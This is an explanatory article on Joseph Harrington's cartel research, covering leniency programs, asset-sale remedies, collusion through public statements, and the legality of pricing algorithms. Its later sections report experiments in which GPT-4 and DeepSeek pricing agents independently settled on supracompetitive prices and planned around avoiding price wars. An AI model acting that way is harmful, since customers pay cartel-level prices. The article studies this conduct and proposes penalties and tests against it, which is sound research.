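A large number of leniency applications does not show that a program is reducing the number of cartels. In *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?*, Harrington and Chang (2015) added the authority's workload to their earlier model of how cartels form and end. Previous studies had assumed that a leniency program leaves the rest of enforcement unchanged. In the new model, the authority accepts every leniency case and wins a smaller share of its other cases as its total caseload grows.

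The leniency applications come from cartels that are already collapsing. Suppose an authority can win 20 cases a year, all against working cartels. If 12 members of collapsed cartels then apply for leniency, and each application takes as much work as an ordinary case, the authority still wins 20 cases but shuts down only 8 working cartels. Unless the leniency program deters or destabilises enough other cartels, more will survive than without it.

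Harrington and Chang prove that a leniency program will increase the number of cartels if penalties are low enough and leniency cases do not save the authority enough work. The second condition can hold even when a leniency case takes much less work than an ordinary one. Without the program, a collapsing cartel takes up the authority's time only if the authority discovers it and decides to pursue it. If that happens to one collapsing cartel in five, the program adds to the workload unless a leniency case takes less than a fifth of the work of an ordinary one.

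They give some evidence that these conditions could hold. In the European Union, a firm applied for leniency before the cartel had ended in only 13 of 110 cases with a leniency recipient between 1996 and 2012, according to figures from the economist Jun Zhou. A former chief economist at the European Commission said that leniency cases seemed to take as long as others. Chile capped fines at about $25 million per defendant, although one suspected cartel there operated in a chicken market with annual sales of around $1 billion. This evidence does not show that a leniency program has increased the number of cartels anywhere.

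The effects of leniency can also differ between industries. Members of an unstable cartel expect it to collapse and set off a race to apply for leniency, so the program raises the penalties they expect. Members of a stable cartel worry more about ordinary investigations, which the program may weaken. In Harrington and Chang's simulations, a program could shorten the lives of unstable cartels while lengthening those of stable ones. Harrington and Chang recommend higher penalties, quicker handling of leniency cases and larger budgets. A program is less risky if the authority was doing little before, because leniency cases then have few ordinary cases to displace.

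### Making convicted firms sell capacity

By 2018, leniency programs had spread to more than 60 countries and unions, yet new cartels kept forming. Even a successful prosecution may not restore competition. Fines and damages punish the firms but leave the market with the same sellers, who may have learned to keep prices high without communicating. In *A Proposal for a Structural Remedy for Illegal Collusion* (2018), Harrington suggested that authorities make some convicted cartel members sell capacity or other productive assets to other firms. He argues that this could deter collusion, compensate harmed customers with lower prices, and make both a new cartel and tacit collusion less likely.

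Harrington (2017), in *The deterrence of collusion by a structural remedy*, showed that making cartel members sell assets can make collusion unprofitable when firms are very patient, which is also when they find it easiest to keep a cartel together. Suppose a firm earns 10 a year by competing and 13 by colluding, and the authority breaks up the cartel after ten years. The firm has gained 30. If the sale of assets leaves it earning 8 a year from then on, it loses that gain over the next fifteen years and falls further behind each year after that, whereas a one-off fine has no such lasting effect. A very patient firm will care about these later losses, though an impatient one may not.

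The proposal depends on the idea that spreading capacity among more or stronger rivals makes collusion harder. In *Not from Concentrate*, Barry, Hatfield and colleagues dispute this for industries where rivals also work together. Builders, for example, might compete for a contract and then hire each other as subcontractors. Firms in such an industry can punish a price-cutter by refusing to work with it, so lower concentration need not reduce collusion. Their paper covers market concentration generally, not Harrington's remedy, but their argument suggests that an authority should check how rivals deal with each other before ordering a sale.

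Harrington's *Competitor Coupons* (2023) proposes a remedy to break up any tacit collusion that remains after a cartel's members stop communicating, without requiring them to sell assets. Each convicted firm would give its past customers coupons that they could use only with its rivals, and would pay for the ones they redeemed. This would give the firm a reason to cut its price, since it would pay for fewer coupons if it kept more of those customers.

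### Collusion in plain sight

Leniency works best when an insider can reveal a cartel's secrets, so it is much less useful when firms coordinate through public statements. Harrington searched legal cases and published work for examples of such coordination, and discussed the results in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Coordination and Public Statements Conference Call with Professor Joe Harrington* (2020). He described the study, "Collusion in Plain Sight", as joint work with Ehson Kashfipour, then a recent graduate of Wharton and Penn's law school. It appeared in the *Antitrust Law Journal* in 2022.

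The firms most often used earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors and analysts. Harrington distinguishes three types of statement:

- A firm says what it will do if a rival acts, such as keeping a price increase in place if others match it.
- An executive predicts what the industry will do, which may encourage rivals to make the prediction come true.
- An executive says what rivals should do, such as cutting capacity across the industry.

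Harrington considers the third type the most egregious. His example of the first type comes from Atlanta, where Delta and AirTran were the main airlines. In July 2008, Delta said it had no plans to charge for a first checked bag. In October, an analyst asked AirTran's chief executive about such a fee. He replied that AirTran had not introduced one, mainly because Delta had not, and that it would rather follow than lead. Two weeks later, Delta announced a $15 fee starting on 5 December. A week after that, AirTran announced the same fee with the same starting date.

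Delta's internal documents showed that AirTran's statement had raised Delta's estimate of the chance that AirTran would follow from 50% to 90%. The two-firm pricing game shows why that could matter. A firm that raises its price earns 3 if its rival follows and 1 if not, compared with 2 if both keep prices low. Raising the price therefore earns an average of 2 at a 50% chance, no better than keeping it low, and 2.8 at 90%. The documents are good evidence that the statement changed Delta's expectations, but they do not show what AirTran's chief executive intended when he made it in answer to an analyst's question.

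Harrington thinks American courts have been too deferential in such cases. He wants them to treat an accepted public invitation to collude like a private one, as illegal regardless of its effects. He also wants judges to let more of these lawsuits reach discovery, when plaintiffs can demand internal documents like Delta's. He says the Department of Justice should bring more cases instead of leaving them to private plaintiffs. The Federal Trade Commission can act against an invitation that nobody accepted, but it has generally just told the firm not to do it again. Harrington argues that this does little to deter firms, and calls for published guidelines and the largest penalties the law allows.

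Firms have legitimate reasons to speak publicly. Investors want forecasts, securities law requires some disclosures, and customers may want notice of a price increase. Advance price announcements are a hard case because they help customers plan, but they also let a firm test an increase without losing sales. The firm can announce an increase for next month, see whether its rivals do the same, and withdraw it if they do not. Harrington would judge such cases individually. He advises executives to talk about their own company's plans and be very careful about predicting or recommending what rivals will do.

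This rule is clearer than a ban on "signalling", but it would not catch every case, since rivals can learn a great deal from what a firm says about its own plans. The study does not show how common the practice is, because Harrington included only episodes that had led to legal cases and in which he was fairly confident that the firms meant to coordinate. He guessed that there might be many more.

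Authorities can also look for collusion by screening what firms say, as they already screen prices and market shares. Tomaso Duso, Harrington, Carl Kreuzberg and Geza Sapi have developed a tool that, according to ProMarket's *Joseph E. Harrington, Jr* page, helps authorities identify potential collusion through public communications. A suspicious remark would be only a lead, and an investigator would still need to know who was listening, what rivals did next and whether the speaker had another reason for making it.

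### Work for authorities, courts and companies

Much of Harrington's contact with authorities has been through talks. By February 2021, he had presented his work to fourteen of them, including the European Commission, both American antitrust agencies and the authorities of Chile, Japan and South Africa. He spoke at the Chilean authority's annual competition day on screening in 2011, cartels and mergers in 2016, and algorithmic pricing in 2024. He also took part in a Federal Trade Commission panel on algorithms in 2018.

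He has also taught officials and judges. He gave courses on collusive practices at South Africa's Competition Commission in 2010 and 2015 and a course on cartels at the World Bank in 2017. In 2014 he taught at an institute on antitrust economics for American judges.

Some of Harrington's policy papers were commissioned. He wrote his 2006 paper on leniency for a symposium whose sponsors included the research centre of Japan's Fair Trade Commission. Japan's leniency program took effect that same month, so the paper compared a design already in law with the American and European ones. In October 2015 he wrote a background paper for a session on industries with repeated cartels at the OECD's Global Forum on Competition. It covered why some markets are more prone to collusion and what to do about them, and gave his own suggestions, not OECD policy.

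Harrington has joined friend-of-the-court briefs, in which people who are not parties to a case offer arguments to help the judges. Two went to the US Supreme Court, in *Empagran* (2004) and *Motorola Mobility* (2015), which concerned how far American antitrust law applies to cartels that operate across borders. He also joined briefs to federal appeals courts on the merger of AT&T and Time Warner in 2018 and in *Giordano v. Saks* in 2023.

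In separate consulting work, he has advised law firms, economic consultancies and companies on detecting cartels and on how pricing algorithms and artificial intelligence affect competition, according to BRG. In a 2021 article, he argued that these three groups should also screen for cartels instead of leaving it to the authorities.

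## Unlawful agreement and pricing algorithms

Leniency programs assume that somebody at each firm knows about the collusion and could report it. If firms use software that learns to set prices, there may be no such person. In a March 2012 lecture at the University of Florida's law school, "Game-Theoretic Ruminations on Section 1 of the Sherman Act", Harrington argued that firms would not be liable if such software learned to collude by itself. As far as he knows, nobody had argued this before.

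Harrington (2017), in *Practices to be Explained and Policy Guidance to be Provided*, a lecture in Jerusalem, compared several uses of pricing software. Sellers who agree on a price and use software to keep to it are engaged in ordinary illegal price fixing, as online sellers of wall posters were in 2013–14. He left open whether a platform such as Uber breaks the law by setting prices for drivers who might otherwise compete. For firms that independently adopt software that then learns to collude, he wrote "Legal" on his slide, followed by "How do we make it illegal?"

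Harrington gave his answer in the 2018 paper on autonomous artificial agents, which was background reading for a New York bar association panel that January. In November he spoke at a Federal Trade Commission hearing on algorithms and artificial intelligence.

### Why this collusion may be lawful

Harrington uses the term "autonomous artificial agent" for software that combines a pricing rule, which turns market data into a price, with a learning procedure that changes the rule to earn more. In his example, the managers of two competing firms each adopt such an agent without understanding how it works or knowing that the other has adopted one. Profits dip while the programs experiment, then rise as both settle on rules that reward high prices and punish low ones. Both managers are pleased with the results and keep the software.

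Section 1 requires an agreement, or shared understanding, and courts generally want evidence of communication. The two managers never communicated, and they chose their software independently, without foreseeing what it would do. Harrington concludes that their firms have not broken the law, although customers may pay as much as they would to a cartel. Even if courts relaxed their demand for evidence of communication, the firms would not be liable, because there was no agreement to prove.

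Harrington argues that a firm would be liable through its pricing software only if the software itself reached an understanding with a rival's software. One objection is that firms are responsible for their software, just as American courts hold a company responsible for an employee who fixes prices, even against express instructions. But the employee in such a case has made an agreement.

Harrington doubts that pricing algorithms could have a mutual understanding, and cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out correct answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. On this view, two programs can coordinate prices without understanding that they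 are doing so, and therefore without mutual understanding.

Harrington's argument does not depend on Searle's, which is contested. Even if a program understood its own pricing, he says, it would also have to recognise a similar understanding in the other program, and he doubts that a court would accept this. Lawyers at Hausfeld objected that programmers can build compliance with the Sherman Act into software. Harrington replied that courts define compliance as not communicating with rivals, so software that responds only to market data already complies.

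The managers' ignorance matters more than the philosophy. Harrington reads Section 1 more strictly than the courts do. He thinks firms that admit to knowingly keeping prices high in parallel have broken it, even if they never communicated. Managers who buy learning software because they expect it to collude with a rival's are therefore a harder case for him than the two managers in his example. Such managers may become more common as the research becomes better known.

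### Banning the pricing rule

Courts can examine a pricing program's strategy in its code, whereas they cannot observe a manager's plan to reward and punish rivals. Harrington therefore proposes a ban on pricing rules that use reward and punishment to support supracompetitive prices, whatever the firm knew or intended. An authority could prove a breach by reading the code, or by feeding the program market data and recording the prices it sets.

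The ban would also avoid an old objection to outlawing tacit collusion. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. Although a manager could hardly ignore those reactions, a programmer could write a pricing algorithm that does.

Reading the code works for simple programs. Suppose a program can charge a high or low price and remembers only the two firms' prices from the previous period. It stores a score for each price in each of four possible situations, or eight scores in all. If the high price scores best only when both firms priced high last time, the program will respond to any price cut by pricing low from then on. With deep learning, which uses large neural networks, the code reveals little, so an authority would have to test the program's outputs. It could change the rivals' prices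 while holding demand constant and see how the program responds. But the program may have changed since it set the prices that aroused suspicion.

The harder task is deciding which pricing rules to ban. Harrington suggests comparing the chance that a ban covers a collusive rule with the chance that it covers a competitive one. If those chances were 80% and 4%, the ratio would be 20, which is promising. He is fairly hopeful because the useful features of pricing software, such as estimating demand and adjusting quickly to it, do not require influencing rivals' future prices. Purely as an illustration, he considers a ban on rules that always match a rival's price. Matching is common in known cases of collusion, whereas a competing firm might raise its price by only 5% when a rival raises its price by 10%. He wants researchers to simulate markets, find the features that distinguish collusive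 rules, and check that banning those features lowers prices.

In November 2020, Harrington and four Italian economists, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, brought the problem to a wider scientific audience with "Protecting Consumers from Collusive Prices Due to AI", published in *Science*.

### What the experiments show

Harrington's 2018 paper relied on very simple simulations. The most important was by the same four Italian economists. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price in each situation and updates it from experience. In each of 1,000 runs, two programs played the repeated pricing game for a million periods. The programs ended up competing in 18.3% of runs. They punished a price cut for one period in 43% of runs, and forever in 9.2%. Collusion took an average of 165,000 periods to emerge, or about 115 days if prices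 change every minute.

The one-period punishment was slightly too weak to deter a rational firm. Undercutting raised a program's profit from 1 to 1.5, a gain of 0.5. The punishment then cut its profit from 1 to 0.5, but the program discounted next period's profit by 5%, making the loss worth 0.475. High prices in a simulation may therefore be partly due to imperfect learning.

Harrington cites a 2015 study by William Cooper and two colleagues of pricing programs that ignore rivals' prices when they estimate demand. If two such programs happen to raise their prices together, each loses few customers and may underestimate how sensitive customers are to price. Both then keep their prices high. Harrington does not count this as collusion, because neither program rewards or punishes the other. His definition clearly separates this mechanism from collusion, but a ban based on that definition would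 leave these customers overcharged.

In 2024 Harrington wrote that nobody had yet documented learning software producing supracompetitive prices in a real market. But language models, which can set prices without being trained to, have strengthened the experimental evidence. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the main experiment, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, seeing each other's past prices but unable to communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents consistently reached supracompetitive prices, and newer models did too.

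Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices, which were higher when the instructions warned against undermining profitability than when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor increases sales volume. The agents also wrote plans for their own later use, often about avoiding price wars. When the researchers went back to an earlier point in a run and added a concern about price wars to an agent's plans, the agent charged significantly more. This is good evidence that the agents' expectation of retaliation helped to keep prices high.

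Garra repeated the main experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. Prices ended above the competitive level in 16 of 21 runs with the profitability wording and in 6 of 21 with the undercutting wording. But the agents responded more strongly to each other's previous prices with the undercutting wording, the opposite of the GPT-4 result. An authority that tested only whether a program reacts to rivals could therefore flag the agents that charged less. Applying Harrington's ban would require evidence that the reactions support high prices.

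### Does Section 1 already apply?

In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (July 2026), Sethi argues that algorithms that collude already violate Section 1. Sethi says courts tolerate ordinary tacit collusion because they cannot reliably prove it from prices and have no sensible way to stop it. Neither reason applies to algorithms, because experts can test them and courts can order firms to use different ones. Sethi therefore treats a firm's use of a collusive algorithm as the extra element that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful agreement.

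Sethi and Harrington agree on most of the economics but rely on different laws. Harrington thought his ban would not fit Section 1 and suggested using Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement. Customers can sue under Section 1 but not Section 5.

No court has decided a case about software that learned to collude by itself. Sethi gives a strong reason for courts to change how they define an agreement, but they may not do so. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act would also be difficult to apply. In 2024 a judge allowed the commission to pursue a Section 5 claim over an Amazon pricing algorithm, but Sethi reads the ruling as requiring proof of anticompetitive intent, which the managers in Harrington's example lacked.

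### When competitors buy the same algorithm

Many firms buy pricing software from third-party developers instead of writing it, and competitors may use the same algorithm. Unlike a firm that designs its own software, a developer wants to profit from selling it rather than using it. In a 2022 article in *Management Science*, Harrington modelled the developer's incentives in a market with two firms. He extended the model to many firms in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (2024) to find out how prices change as more of them adopt the software.

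The firms in the 2024 model have the same costs and face the same pattern of rising and falling demand. The software can adjust prices to these changes, while a firm without it must charge one price throughout. The developer chooses how the software sets prices and what fee to charge.

If each firm decides independently whether to buy the software, the most it will pay is the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it. Suppose the developer designs the software to set a higher average price, and this adds 10 to the profit of a firm that buys it but 15 to the profit of a firm that doesn't buy it and undercuts the others. The most a firm would pay then falls by 5. The developer therefore keeps the average price at the competitive level and makes its money from the software's ability to adjust prices as demand changes.

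If firms agree that either all of them will buy the software or none will, no firm can stay out while the others adopt it. The developer then designs the software to maximise the adopters' joint profit, as a cartel manager would. The more firms adopt it, the fewer are left to undercut them and the higher the price. The table gives average prices from Harrington's formulas, using the values in his illustrations.

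| Share of firms adopting | Independent: all firms | Coordinated: adopters | Coordinated: other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 88 | 97 | 89 |
| **50%** | 88 | 113 | 94 |
| **75%** | 88 | 142 | 105 |

Harrington proposes testing whether the average price charged by firms that adopt a pricing algorithm rises with the share of firms that adopt it. Such a rise would be evidence of an unlawful agreement between the algorithm's developer and at least some of the adopters. He prefers this test to comparing adopters' prices with those of other firms, because adopters may have lower costs.

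Individual customers can pay a different price than before even when the average price is unchanged. With 75% adoption and no agreement, a customer who buys when demand is 20 above its average of 100 pays about 111. The price would be 102 if the same firms had designed their own software to follow demand.

This also creates a risk of error. If the sample covers only periods with demand at 120, the average price would rise from 100 to 111 as adoption went from 25% to 75%, even without an agreement. The data therefore need to cover the full range of demand for which the developer designed the software. If low-cost firms adopt first, adopters' average price may rise because higher-cost firms join later, while if high-cost firms adopt first, the average may fall and hide an agreement. The test also fails if every firm in the market is colluding, including those without the software, because the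 price then stays at the monopoly level however many adopt.

Harrington proposes a second test that does not need market prices. An investigator would enter many levels of demand into the software and compare the prices it sets at different adoption rates. Higher adoption should raise prices at nearly every level of demand if there is an agreement, but only when demand is above average if there is not.

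Assad, Clark and colleagues found that pricing software raised profit margins at German petrol stations, but only at those with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Calder-Wang and Kim found that wider use of rent-setting software can raise rents both in buildings that use it and in those that don't. Harrington says the petrol study supports his test's main prediction. But software that learned to reward and punish rivals, as in his 2018 example, could produce the same pattern without an agreement. His model does not allow for this because its software responds only to demand.

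In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that hotels do not make an unlawful agreement merely by subscribing to the same pricing service, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Plaintiffs in such cases therefore need further evidence of coordination, which Harrington's test could provide.

In a draft dated 19 January 2024, Harrington stated that no party in the current cases over third-party pricing algorithms had retained him. By 11 July, he had disclosed that a defendant in private litigation over hotels' use of a data analytics company had retained him after he began the study. He added that nobody had funded the study and that no client had reviewed it or had a right to. The January draft already contained the main test and its predictions, and the July version added the test that uses the software alone.

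### Penalties for language-model agents

Garra also tested whether penalties could restrain language-model agents, in an experiment published in September 2026. Garra borrowed from Harrington's 2005 model of cartel pricing, in which damages grow with the overcharge. In each period, Garra multiplied an agent's accumulated overcharges by a probability of detection and subtracted the result from its profit. The agents saw the reduced profit but did not know about the penalty.

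Garra compared this with a warning that somebody was monitoring the market, and with adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. The table shows the results for the profitability wording, with seven runs of each treatment. The monopoly price with two sellers was 1.93.

| Treatment | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
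| **None** | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| **Warning** | 1.58 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| **Penalty** | 1.51 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| **Third seller** | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty brought prices close to the competitive level, which suggests that the incentive in Harrington's model can work on agents that do not know the rule. But the experiment used only one model and few runs, so the difference between the penalty and the warning could be due to chance. Garra also calibrated the size of the penalty and calculated it from the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which a real authority would have to estimate. A court would have to find an agreement before it could impose such damages under Section 1, and on Harrington's 2018 reading, agents that reached high prices by themselves have not made one.
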